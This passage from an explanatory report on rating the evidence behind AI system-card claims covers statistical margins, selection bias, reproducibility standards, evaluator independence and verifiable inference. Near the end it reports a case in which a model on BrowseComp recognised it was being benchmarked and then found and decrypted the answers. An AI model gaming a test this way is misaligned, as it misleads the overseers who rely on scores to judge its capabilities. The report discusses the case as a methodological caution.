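To support a claim of equivalence, a developer has to name a margin, the largest difference it would regard as unimportant. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard method, two one-sided tests. One is used to rule out that the new model is worse by more than the margin, and the other to rule out that it is better by more than the margin. If both succeed, the developer can claim equivalence within that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. In the example above, that interval runs from about −9 to +3, so the claim would fail with a margin of 5 points.

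For many safety claims, the only test that matters is whether the new model is worse than the old one, because few people would object if it refused more bomb-making requests.

Choosing the margin takes judgment. *Conditional equivalence testing* points out that too wide a margin makes the claim meaningless and too narrow a margin makes equivalence very hard to show. Some fields have conventions. For example, studies of how well the body absorbs a drug routinely count a difference of less than 20% as equivalent. AI safety has no such convention, so developers should choose the margin before they see the results and explain why a difference of that size would not matter.

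Narrow margins are expensive. If two models are in fact equally good and disagree on a share d of the items, the number of items needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin m is about:

n = 8.56 × d / m²

Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Compression usually means storing a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The typical pair disagreed on 12% of items. At that rate, a margin of 3 points requires about 1,140 items, 2 points requires 2,570 and 1 point requires 10,270. Singh gets lower figures (1,855 items for 2 points, for example) by using a factor of 6.18 instead of 8.56. The smaller factor gives an 80% chance of passing each of the two one-sided tests, but only about a 60% chance of passing both.

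Singh also audited published claims that compression had done little or no harm. Sixteen claims from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation were eligible. None stated a margin in advance or came with item-by-item results for the relevant tasks. Ten gave no number, only words such as "negligible".

Five of the 16 claims were impossible to assess numerically. For four, the source left out essential information, such as the number of items or the original model's score, or showed the main evidence only as an image of a chart. The fifth used a graded score for image captions, which didn't fit Singh's method of marking each item right or wrong.

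For the remaining 11, Singh applied a margin of 2 points and estimated the rate of disagreement from similar models. By Singh's lower item counts, ten of the tests had enough items, and whether the other one did depended on the estimated rate. A test with enough items could have shown equivalence, but didn't necessarily do so. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false. The main weakness in this small sample was the reporting, which is much easier to fix than the size of a test.

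Item-by-item results would also show changes that don't appear in the totals. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same score as the original, but in 128 of those it got different items right. If an old model and a new one each refuse 94% of 500 harmful prompts, each answers 30, and it matters whether the new model's 30 include requests about biological weapons that the old model refused.

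### "The best of several versions"

Developers usually try several versions of a model and release the one that scores best. Some of that version's advantage is likely to be luck, and luck tends to raise the top score more when developers try more versions.

If ten equally good versions each have a score with a standard error of 1.5 points, and the errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard errors, or about 2.3 points, above the true value. The average excess is 0.56 standard errors for two versions, 1.16 for five and about 2.0 for 27.

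Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If their scores have correlation ρ, the multiplier shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve the 2.3 points.

The same thing happens when a developer picks the best of several prompts or checkpoints. The direction of the bias depends on the claim. Picking the version with the fewest harmful answers makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's practice of reporting the highest dangerous-capability score from several versions has the opposite effect.

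Testing the chosen version again on new items removes the problem. Otherwise, the developer can say how many versions it tried and give all their scores.

Outsiders rarely have this information. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore start from one model's published lead over another and ask how many hidden versions there could have been with the lead still statistically supported. The answer depends on how strongly the versions' scores are correlated, which outsiders don't know either, so the result is a curve showing the number for each possible correlation. Yang and Chen use 27 versions as a reference point because Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison site before one release and published the best.

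Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which a model ranked just above one from another provider. In 391 of these, the lead was too small to pass an ordinary significance test, even without a correction for hidden versions. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. The leads behind most leaderboard claims are too small to mean much, so hidden selection is a secondary problem for them.

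Three leads passed the ordinary test. When Yang and Chen assumed 27 hidden versions with a correlation of at least 0.56, none of the three passed under their main model. On a later edition of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors did pass.

A lead that passes the test is labeled "provider-certified". If the statistical model can't handle the case, the label is "model-insufficient". The worst label, "not margin-certified", means the published lead is too small to establish an advantage under the stated assumptions. There is no "refuted" label, because a lead that fails the test may still be real. "Not margin-certified" also doesn't imply that the provider tested any hidden versions. These labels are a good model for an evidence profile, where a low rating should describe the evidence without suggesting that the claim is false.

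### A rating scale

The scale below rates how well the numbers support a particular claim. The ratings assume that the test represents real use, because that question is covered under relevance.

| Rating | What it requires |
|---|---|
| **Strong** | The developer reports the number of items and runs, and any threshold or margin the claim needs. The interval allows for related items, repeated runs and selection, and every value in it is consistent with the claim. |
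| **Moderate** | Every value in the interval is consistent with the claim, but the person rating it had to assume something, such as a margin or that the items were unrelated. |
| **Weak** | The developer reports enough to calculate an interval, and some of the values in it would make the claim untrue. |
| **Not assessable** | The developer leaves out something essential, such as the number of items or the score used for comparison. |

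For a claim that no failures occurred, the interval runs from zero to 3/n, and the developer should say what failure rate would be acceptable. To support a claim that two models are comparable, the interval for the difference must fit inside the margin. A strong rating for a claim about the best of several versions requires either a new test of the chosen version or an interval that allows for the number of versions tried.

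A bare score, such as "the model refuses 94% of harmful prompts", includes no threshold, so the rater has to decide how precise the number needs to be and record that decision next to the rating.

The same data can justify different ratings for different claims. If the 500 prompts are unrelated and the developer tested only one version, a score of 94% is strong support for "refuses at least 90%" and weak support for "refuses at least 93%". 300 independent trials without a failure strongly support a failure rate below 1 in 50 but only weakly support one below 1 in 1,000.

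## Rating reproducibility

A narrow confidence interval makes chance an unlikely explanation for a result, but it does not reveal a bug in the scoring code or a number copied wrongly into a table. The best way to catch such mistakes is for someone else to rerun the test.

People call a result "reproducible" when the developer has published enough for others to rerun the test, when someone has actually rerun it, or when someone has reached the same finding with a different test. None of these guarantees the others. For example, a well-documented test may never be rerun because nobody will pay for it, and a government institute may rerun a test whose details the public never sees.

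### The ACM badges

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, has separate labels for these situations. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* describes three independent badges that a research paper can earn for its artifacts, such as software, datasets and analysis scripts. Two of the badges come in two versions. The badges can be adapted fairly easily to claims about AI models.

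| ACM badge | What it means for a paper | Equivalent for a claim in a system card |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The artifacts are in a permanent public archive | The test items, code and settings are public |
| Artifacts Evaluated (Functional or Reusable) | Independent reviewers found that the artifacts are documented, complete and in working order | An outsider has checked that the test runs and that nothing essential is missing |
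| Results Validated: Reproduced | Another team got the same result using the authors' artifacts | An outsider has rerun the developer's test |
| Results Validated: Replicated | Another team got the same result using artifacts it developed itself | An outsider has reached the same finding with a different test |

The words "reproduced" and "replicated" are easy to confuse. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that ACM swapped its definitions of the two to match other sciences, so badges from before mid-May 2020 have the opposite meaning. An evidence profile should state what someone did instead of using either word.

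Rerunning a benchmark and running a different test catch different problems. If the benchmark's answer key contains errors, everyone who reruns it will get the same wrong score. In the original version of *Artifact Review and Badging*, ACM acknowledged that repeating a result with the authors' own materials is a weak form of confirmation, though an important first step. A different test avoids the original's mistakes, but a disagreement between the two is harder to interpret because they may measure different things.

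ACM asks that a rerun agree with the original results within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, not that it match exactly, and that any differences leave the paper's main claims unchanged. The *Call for Artifacts* for OOPSLA 2026, a programming conference that awards the badges, asks authors to list each claim, say how to check it and indicate how much the results may vary. In its example, a paper reports that 970 of 1,031 benchmarks pass, and its authors warn that as few as 930 may pass on a slower machine.

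AI developers could set a tolerance for reproducing their scores by running their own tests twice. Suppose a model refuses 94% of 500 harmful prompts, and two runs disagree on 4% of the prompts. By the paired formula for comparing two models, a rerun that differs only by chance should usually land within 1.96 × √(0.04/500), or about 1.8 points, of the original score. An outsider who got 93% would have confirmed the result, while a score of 88% would suggest that the setup was different.

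### What a rerun needs

Several organizations have published lists of what evaluators should report. One of the most detailed is *Best Practice* by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The table below combines its recommendations with those from the other guides in this section.

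| What to report | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider and dates | One name can refer to several versions, and providers can serve the same model in different ways |
| System prompt and prompt templates | Small changes in wording or format can change the answers |
| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | These control how random the output is and how much the model reasons before answering |
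| Token limit | Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and a model that reaches the limit too early may never give its answer |
| Safeguards | Refusals and filters can lower a capability score |
| Items and attempts | The developer may have used part of a benchmark, or counted the best of several attempts |
| Test software | Two programs can run the same benchmark differently, so the exact version matters |
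| Scoring rules | These include how software extracts answers and, if a model judges them, which model and what instructions it had |
| For agents: tools, environment and limits | An agent with more tools, steps or time can usually complete more tasks |

Some of these details look trivial but have large effects. For example, Singh's change to the rule for extracting answers more than doubled a model's math score.

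The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* also recommends publishing random seeds, which fix the software's random choices, and linking to runnable code. Even then, two runs may differ. Setting the temperature to zero is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words, but the International Network warns that outputs still vary, for example because of how a provider groups requests into batches. Providers may also serve a compressed version of a model or limit it to less text.

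The International Network advises evaluators to check early results against the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it makes the rerun less independent. An evaluator who adjusts the setup until the scores match, and then stops looking for errors, provides little confirmation of the developer's results. Outside evaluators should therefore report what they changed after seeing the developer's scores.

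Outsiders also can no longer repeat a test once the company retires a model version that it never released for download, however well the company documented the test. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends recording the exact model identifier, how the researchers got access, the region and the dates of the runs.

### How often the settings are missing

Evaluation Cards shows how rarely this information reaches the public record. For an ordinary test, the software of Reuel and colleagues looks for just two settings, the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For tests of agents, it also looks for the test software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. It then calculates a flag:

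flag = 1 − (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Each f is 1 if the record includes that field and 0 if it doesn't. The flag is therefore 1 if any field is missing and 0 otherwise. The platform also lists the missing fields, so readers can see whether a result lacks one setting or all of them.

Of 50,461 results, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one required field. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every result for an agent lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits.

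Reuel and colleagues also looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and a third party had reported results. On average, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic fields, compared with 16.6% for the third parties' records.

These figures cover only what is in the database, and developers may have published more. The database draws on structured records, leaderboards and community contributions, so it could miss a temperature that a developer mentions only in the text of a system card. Such omissions might account for some of the zeros, but a reader who has only the database would still lack that information.

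Documentation completeness is a separate score, and it applies to a benchmark rather than to one model's result. It covers 28 fields, including the benchmark's purpose, scoring and known limitations:

completeness = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₈) / 28

Most fields score 0 or 1. A field with several parts gets a fraction, so one with two of its four parts filled in scores 0.5.

The median benchmark scored 10.7%, the equivalent of three fields out of 28. Much of this low score seems to reflect gaps in the database. Many of the fields come from benchmark descriptions that another tool generates automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, the 64 with such a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. The median benchmark has no description, so its low score doesn't show whether its designers documented it well elsewhere.

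The two signals can disagree. MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, has 26 of the 28 fields filled in, but 98% of its 5,079 results lack the temperature, the token limit or both. Readers can find out what the benchmark is for, but they can't be confident of using the right settings if they try to reproduce most of its scores.

A result can also pass the reproducibility check without being reproducible, because the check requires only two of the easiest details to report, or five for an agent. It doesn't cover random seeds, hardware or whether the software gives the same output each time, and it doesn't require the prompt or the scoring rules.

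Neither signal measures how good the test is, so a badly designed benchmark with thorough documentation would score well on both. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as evidence of a rigorous evaluation. The EvalEval Coalition's guide advises developers to treat a low documentation figure as "a backlog, not a verdict", and this is good advice for readers too.

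### The STREAM standard

Software can easily check a system card for a few fields, but someone has to read the card to judge whether its explanations are adequate. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues provide a checklist for this in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (August 2025), which they published after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The checklist covers benchmarks for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, though they expect it would be fairly simple to extend to other risks.

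| Category | Number of criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which threat the test concerns |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many items the test has and how graders mark them |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the developer tested, with what prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | The average score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
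| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

A report gets 1 point for each criterion it meets, 0.5 for each it partly meets and 0 for each it doesn't meet. McCaslin and colleagues define a minimum for partial credit and a higher standard for full credit. For elicitation, for example, the minimum includes a brief description of the prompts, sampling strategy, tools and any agent software. Full credit requires much more detail, including sampling settings such as temperature and the limits on tokens or time.

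STREAM's categories on test construction and elicitation matter most for rerunning an evaluation. The others mainly help readers interpret the result, so a report could score fairly well overall and still leave out the prompts. The individual criteria are therefore a better guide to reproducibility than the total score.

STREAM counts only information in the model report itself. This helps readers who want all the evidence in one place, but it is too strict for rating reproducibility. If a report links to a public repository with the exact code and settings, an outsider can rerun the test just as well.

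Like Evaluation Cards, STREAM assesses how a test is reported, not its quality. McCaslin and colleagues say a report could meet the standard even if its evaluations were highly flawed, as long as it gave outsiders enough information to find the flaws.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three researchers independently assessed most of the tests, but only one person made the initial assessment for Gemini. All three discussed their disagreements, and they gave the companies a chance to object.

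They counted 23 criteria rather than 28, apparently because some are alternatives (a test may have human or automated graders, for instance). At least one report fully satisfied eight of the 23, and at least one partly satisfied another eight. No report met the remaining seven, which included:

- giving an example question from the test;
- describing elicitation in full;
- stating concretely what evidence would have overturned the conclusion about the model's capabilities.

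Only the gap in elicitation directly prevents a rerun.

Individual tests scored lower than the combined figures suggest. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The highest score for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google's. The companies also left out different things. On versions of the same virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues reasonably conclude that each company could improve its reporting by copying the others.

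These reports predate STREAM, so they can't show whether the standard has changed anything. Reed and colleagues chose them partly because they were unusually detailed, and recommended similar studies of later models. No one seems to have published an application of STREAM to reports from 2026, and the 2025 findings may not describe current system cards.

### Test items that developers cannot publish

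Developers have two good reasons to keep test items private. Public items can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well because they have seen the answers. Some items also contain dangerous information, such as questions and answers about weapons.

Developers leave out far more information than these reasons apply to. Publishing a token limit or the version number of the test software would not spoil a test or help anyone build a weapon. The case for withholding is stronger for the methods testers use to get around safeguards, which could help attackers. Reed and colleagues suggest that some elicitation details may also be commercially valuable.

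Developers can publish a single example item, which Reed and colleagues point out carries much less risk of contamination than releasing the whole test. Their case study is a private set of 33 questions about knowledge of biological weapons, described in the Claude 4 report. Readers can't tell from the description whether the questions ask a model to recall facts or to plan, or how difficult they are, but one example could make much of this clear.

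If publishing the example would be dangerous, STREAM allows developers to redact major parts of it, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. OpenAI published such redacted examples in 2024. For full credit, the developer must also say whether the example is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance, since it could otherwise choose the most impressive question.

A single test item helps readers interpret a result but doesn't let them rerun the evaluation. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), suggests other options. When the items are hazardous, evaluators can describe how they built and validated the dataset and perhaps provide synthetic examples. When the concern is contamination, they can publish some items and hold back the rest. If a model does much better on the public items than on the private ones, it may have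 been trained on the public ones.

Withholding test items makes a result harder to check. If a developer publishes 100 of its 500 prompts, an outsider can run only those 100, and the margin of error around a score of 94% grows from about 2.1 to 4.7 percentage points. ISED notes that developers can also use released items to generate similar training data, so evaluators may have to withhold a large share. How much to withhold is still debated.

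Another possibility is to share the items with a few trusted organizations. ISED distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the model's developer. The ACM badges are a precedent, since reviewers can award Artifacts Evaluated to materials that never become public. OOPSLA also accepts that authors sometimes can't share their data, but if all the data behind a major claim is private, it asks them to supply alternative data so that reviewers have something meaningful to test. STREAM similarly gives credit for sensitive details withheld from the public if an independent party attests to them.

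### What to record

The simplest way to keep the three kinds of reproducibility apart is to give each its own entry in the evidence profile. The first entry rates whether outsiders could rerun the test:

| Rating | What it requires |
|---|---|
| **Strong** | The items, prompts, settings, software and scoring rules are public, and outsiders can use the exact model version. |
| **Moderate** | Outsiders could run a close version of the test, but they would have to guess some settings or use only part of the items. |
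| **Weak** | Something essential is missing or private, such as the items or the model, so outsiders can't run anything close to the original test. |
| **Not assessable** | The developer has shared the materials with a vetted party, but the public can't tell whether they are sufficient for a rerun. |

The other two entries record any reruns and any different tests of the same claim, including who did them and what they found. If there are none, the entry should read "none known", which doesn't count against the claim because outsiders may not have tried.

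Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 94% of the prompts in HarmBench. In this invented case, the profile might read:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Could outsiders rerun it? | Moderate: the prompts and scoring code are public, but the developer leaves out the system prompt and token limit |
| Reruns | A university laboratory got 93%, within the expected variation |
| Different tests | An independent group wrote 600 new harmful requests, and the model refused 81% |

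The rerun supports the developer's number, and the missing settings evidently made little difference. The result on the different test doesn't contradict the claim about HarmBench, but it would be strong evidence against a broader claim that the model refuses 94% of harmful requests.

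## Rating provenance

Most readers of a system card will never rerun a test, however well the developer documents it. They rely on whoever ran it, so they need to know who that was and what might have influenced the result. A label such as "third-party" tells them only part of this. A fuller record answers six questions:

- **Who designed the test?** A developer that writes its own test may choose questions that suit its model, even without meaning to.
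- **Who ran it?** The tester controls the settings and decides what counts as a mistake.
- **Who paid?** A tester that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to avoid harsh findings.
- **Who could veto publication?** If the developer can block reports, the public may see only the favorable ones.
- **Which checkpoint did they test?** The result may not apply to the version that customers use.
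- **Does the reader see the original record or a summary?** A summary can leave out conditions and unwelcome results.

An evidence profile should include the date of the rating, because the rating can change after a model launches. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, notes that developers report most scores for leading models, and that independent checks follow weeks to months later.

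### What "third-party" leaves open

In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator that works inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work will include testing models and their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. There are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

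Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These ties don't make Accenture's findings wrong, and its access should let it notice things that other outsiders would miss. But readers who see only the label "third-party" won't know that Anthropic is paying Accenture, or that the two companies do other business together.

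Control over publication is harder to see from outside. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Both had recently promised evaluators editorial independence. One person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that information the companies consider secret can matter for judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

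The terms vary between evaluators. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarizes the companies' responses. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and sign off on reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it doesn't seek to approve whole reports but usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

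A developer's veto over publication can bias the public record even if every evaluator is honest. If four laboratories each measure the same model's refusal rate with a standard error of 1.5 points, and the developer allows only the most favorable report to appear, the published figure will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

The three invented evaluations below would all count as third-party in ordinary use.

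| | University laboratory | Consulting firm | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Designed the test** | The laboratory | The developer | The institute |
| **Ran it** | The laboratory | The firm | The institute |
| **Paid** | A research foundation | The developer | The government |
| **Could veto publication** | Nobody | The developer | The developer, for trade secrets |
| **Checkpoint** | The public version | A launch candidate | A version without safeguards |
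| **What readers see** | All outputs | One paragraph in the system card | The institute's summary |

The university laboratory is the most independent, but its result isn't necessarily the most informative, because the laboratory could test only the public version. That version's safeguards may have hidden dangerous abilities that the institute was able to measure. An evidence profile should therefore rate independence without treating it as a measure of quality.

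| Degree of independence | What it requires |
|---|---|
| **Independent** | An outsider chose or designed the test, ran it without the developer's money, and could publish without the developer's approval. |
| **Partly independent** | An outsider ran the test, but the developer designed it, paid for it, or could change or block the report. |
| **First-party** | The developer ran the test. |
| **Not assessable** | The report doesn't say who ran the test or on what terms. |

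The firm and the institute are both partly independent, but for different reasons, so the profile should say which conditions they fail to meet.

### Provenance in Evaluation Cards

The provenance signal in Evaluation Cards labels each result as first-party, third-party or collaborative, and relies on the people who submit results to describe the relationship correctly. It also shows whether more than one party has reported a result, but not who paid or who could veto publication.

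The comparability signal then checks whether scores for the same model and test agree. If they differ by more than 5%, it flags the difference and lists any settings that also differ, such as the temperature or the number of worked examples in the prompt.

Reuel and colleagues report three findings from these signals, each with a different denominator.

| What they counted | Total | Finding |
|---|---|---|
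| Pairs of one model and one benchmark | 49,865 | 98.2% have results from only one party |
| Pairs with results from several parties | About 900 | 7.2%, or about 65, differ by more than the threshold |
| Metric groups with results from several organizations | 181 | 94, or 51.9%, differ by more than the threshold |

The last two rows may seem to conflict, probably because many of the 900 pairs have no metric that several organizations reported, and so no scores to compare. One pair can also include several metrics, so 94 groups could come from 65 pairs.

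The 51.9% describes a very small part of the database, so it is not evidence that half of all published scores fail an outside check. The 98.2% counts results reported by a single party, which is often an outsider rather than the developer. Reporting by developers alone was most common for agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The safety figure probably reflects public benchmarks that anyone can run, so it is weak evidence about the private safety tests in system cards.

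### Testing the 5% threshold

The threshold is the same for every benchmark. Because it ignores sampling variance, it can mislead readers about small tests.

Suppose two organizations test the same model, each on its own random sample of 200 questions, and the model's true score is 70%. By the formula for a difference between separate samples:

SE of difference = √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.046

The two scores can therefore differ by 1.96 × 4.6, or about 9 percentage points, through chance alone. A gap of more than 5 points would occur by chance about 28% of the time. Each organization would need to use about 650 questions to reduce that to 5%.

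If both organizations use the same 200 questions, chance has less effect on the difference between their scores. When their runs disagree on 10% of the questions, the scores should usually differ by no more than about 4.4 points, so a gap of 5 points would deserve some attention.

On large tests, the threshold can instead miss real differences. With 10,000 questions each, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 1.3 points. A gap of 4 points would be strong evidence of a real difference in the model or the setup, but the software wouldn't flag it.

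Chance probably doesn't explain most of the 94 flagged groups. If all 181 groups were like the first example, with two separate samples of 200 questions, about 50 would exceed the threshold by chance. Smaller tests, or groups with more than two organizations, would raise that number. A better flag would compare each gap with its standard error, which would require the database to record how many questions each organization used.

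### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

When a gap is too large to be chance, the other provenance questions can help explain it. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored more than 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. Epoch AI, the research group that created the benchmark, tested o3 after its release in April 2025 and got about 10%, a gap of roughly four standard errors.

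Epoch suggested several possible reasons. OpenAI might have used better software around the model or given it more computing time, and the two organizations had used different sets of problems (180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch). The checkpoint was different too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on another benchmark, said the released o3 was a different model. An OpenAI employee explained that the company had optimized the released version for speed and everyday use.

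Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each factor contributed. Both scores could be accurate, because they describe different versions under different conditions. It would be a mistake to use the December score as a claim about the model customers received in April.

FrontierMath also shows why it matters who paid for a test. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but Epoch disclosed this only around the time of the December announcement. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on that material, but readers needed to know about the access to judge the score.

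### Hashes and signatures

Some of the questions about provenance have technical answers. The table compares three methods.

| Method | What it proves | What it doesn't prove | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash published in advance | A file has not changed since its hash appeared | Who made the file, or whether its contents are accurate | Almost nothing |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact file | That the signer ran the test well or was free to criticize | Very little, apart from keeping the key safe |
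| FlashProve | A particular set of weights produced a particular reply | That the test was fair or the scoring correct | Roughly 70 to 95 times the usual GPU time |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same hash.

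A developer could publish the hash of a private set of test questions before running the test, then release the questions once the model is retired. Anyone could then recompute the hash to confirm that the developer hadn't changed the questions after seeing the results. The developer could still report selectively by publishing hashes for ten files of results and later releasing only the best one, so it should state in advance how many files there are and what each contains.

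A digital signature connects a file to a person or organization. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If evaluators signed the summaries they contribute to system cards, readers could confirm that the developer hadn't changed the wording after the evaluator approved it, though they still wouldn't know what the evaluator had agreed to leave out.

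*A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work* (Schelpe, 2026) shows that an authentic file may prove little. The July report describes Galahad, a commercial system that stores solutions to problems and reuses them with small AI models. It reports that Galahad scored perfectly on 180 new versions of problems from nine families the system had already solved.

Schelpe published SHA-256 hashes for all 41 result files behind the report, so anyone who later obtains a file can confirm that it is the one Schelpe had at publication. The files are available only under a non-disclosure agreement, and the report intentionally leaves out the method.

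That would not be enough to check some of the results. For example, Schelpe reports that, with a store of 4,500 items, an approximate search method retrieved the wrong one 94.3% of the time, while Galahad's exact method made no errors. The approximate method was "deliberately lossy", and the report doesn't give its settings. A genuine result file could confirm that Schelpe recorded 94.3%, but without the settings, nobody can tell whether an ordinary search method would do nearly as badly.

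The main claims are easier to check because Schelpe offers a public website where anyone can watch the system answer problems and see whether it gives identical answers each time. Only the hidden files and the method are not public, though visitors still have to trust the website's counts of tokens and energy.

### FlashProve

A published hash of a model's weights can't by itself show outsiders that a company is serving the model it tested. They would need the weights to check the hash, and most leading developers keep their weights secret.

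A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by showing that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes the basic procedure. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, which commits the provider to that model. With each reply, it sends a proof that the committed model produced the reply.

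Until recently, this was far too slow for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes the best methods as thousands of times slower than running a model normally. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster prototype it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to detect a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who alters replies.

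Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) gives the costs in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*:

- Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, once per model.
- One H100 GPU produces proofs for about 110 tokens per second.
- A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.
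- The GPU time is about 72 times that of running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds.

This overhead is high for a service with millions of users but manageable for an evaluation. For 500 prompts at 1,024 tokens each, one GPU could produce the proofs in about 78 minutes. They would take up 9.4 GB, and checking them one after another would take about 2.4 hours.

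An outside evaluator could record the fingerprint of the model it tested, and customers could later check that their replies came from a model with the same fingerprint. This would fill the gap Abraham and Bucknall found at all nine companies they examined, but only if the developer published the fingerprint in the system card and provided proofs for the live service. Even then, matching weights wouldn't rule out changes to the system prompt or the filters.

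The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify the protocol's main security properties. But as Pogorelec explains, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so people still have to compare them by hand.

### Rating traceability

The evidence profile needs separate entries for independence and traceability, because a developer might publish every output from its own test while an independent laboratory might publish only a summary.

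| Traceability | What it requires |
|---|---|
| **Strong** | The report names the exact version, and readers can see the original outputs and confirm that nobody has altered them. |
| **Moderate** | The report names the exact version, and the testers have published their own account with some of the outputs. |
| **Weak** | Readers have only a summary or a copied score, or the model's name could refer to several versions. |
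| **Not assessable** | The testers describe the original records but let only selected parties see them, as with the internal data that METR has reviewed. |

Schelpe's 94.3% figure is first-party, and its traceability is not assessable while the result files are private. Releasing the files would improve the traceability rating, but reproducibility would stay weak until Schelpe also published the method.

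## Rating whether a test supports the conclusion drawn from it

Relevance needs its own scale because more questions, published code or an outside tester can improve an AI test's other ratings without making the test more relevant to the conclusion. Similarly, a laboratory could measure a car's top speed a thousand times and publish every reading without learning anything about its brakes.

### From a task to a judgment about risk

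Safety arguments usually go from a task to a score, from the score to a capability, and from the capability to a risk. Each step is valid only under its own conditions.

| Step | What must hold | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Task to score | A model scores well only by doing the task, and badly only by failing at it | The model finds the answers online |
| Score to capability | The tasks are typical of the capability and hard enough to separate models, and the testers drew out the model's best performance | The test is too easy to show how much more the model can do |
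| Capability to risk | The capability would make a real difference to someone, given their skills and equipment and the safeguards in place | The model explains a procedure that novices still can't carry out |

The first kind of failure occurred on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking a benchmark, then found and decrypted the answers. Its scores on those questions are poor evidence that it can do ordinary research.

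It is harder to infer capability from a score when the claim is that a model *can't* do something. A single success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the testers used the wrong prompt. Tests can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had tested before could solve. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks and said it would need more hard ones. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed evidence besides the scores to reach that judgment.

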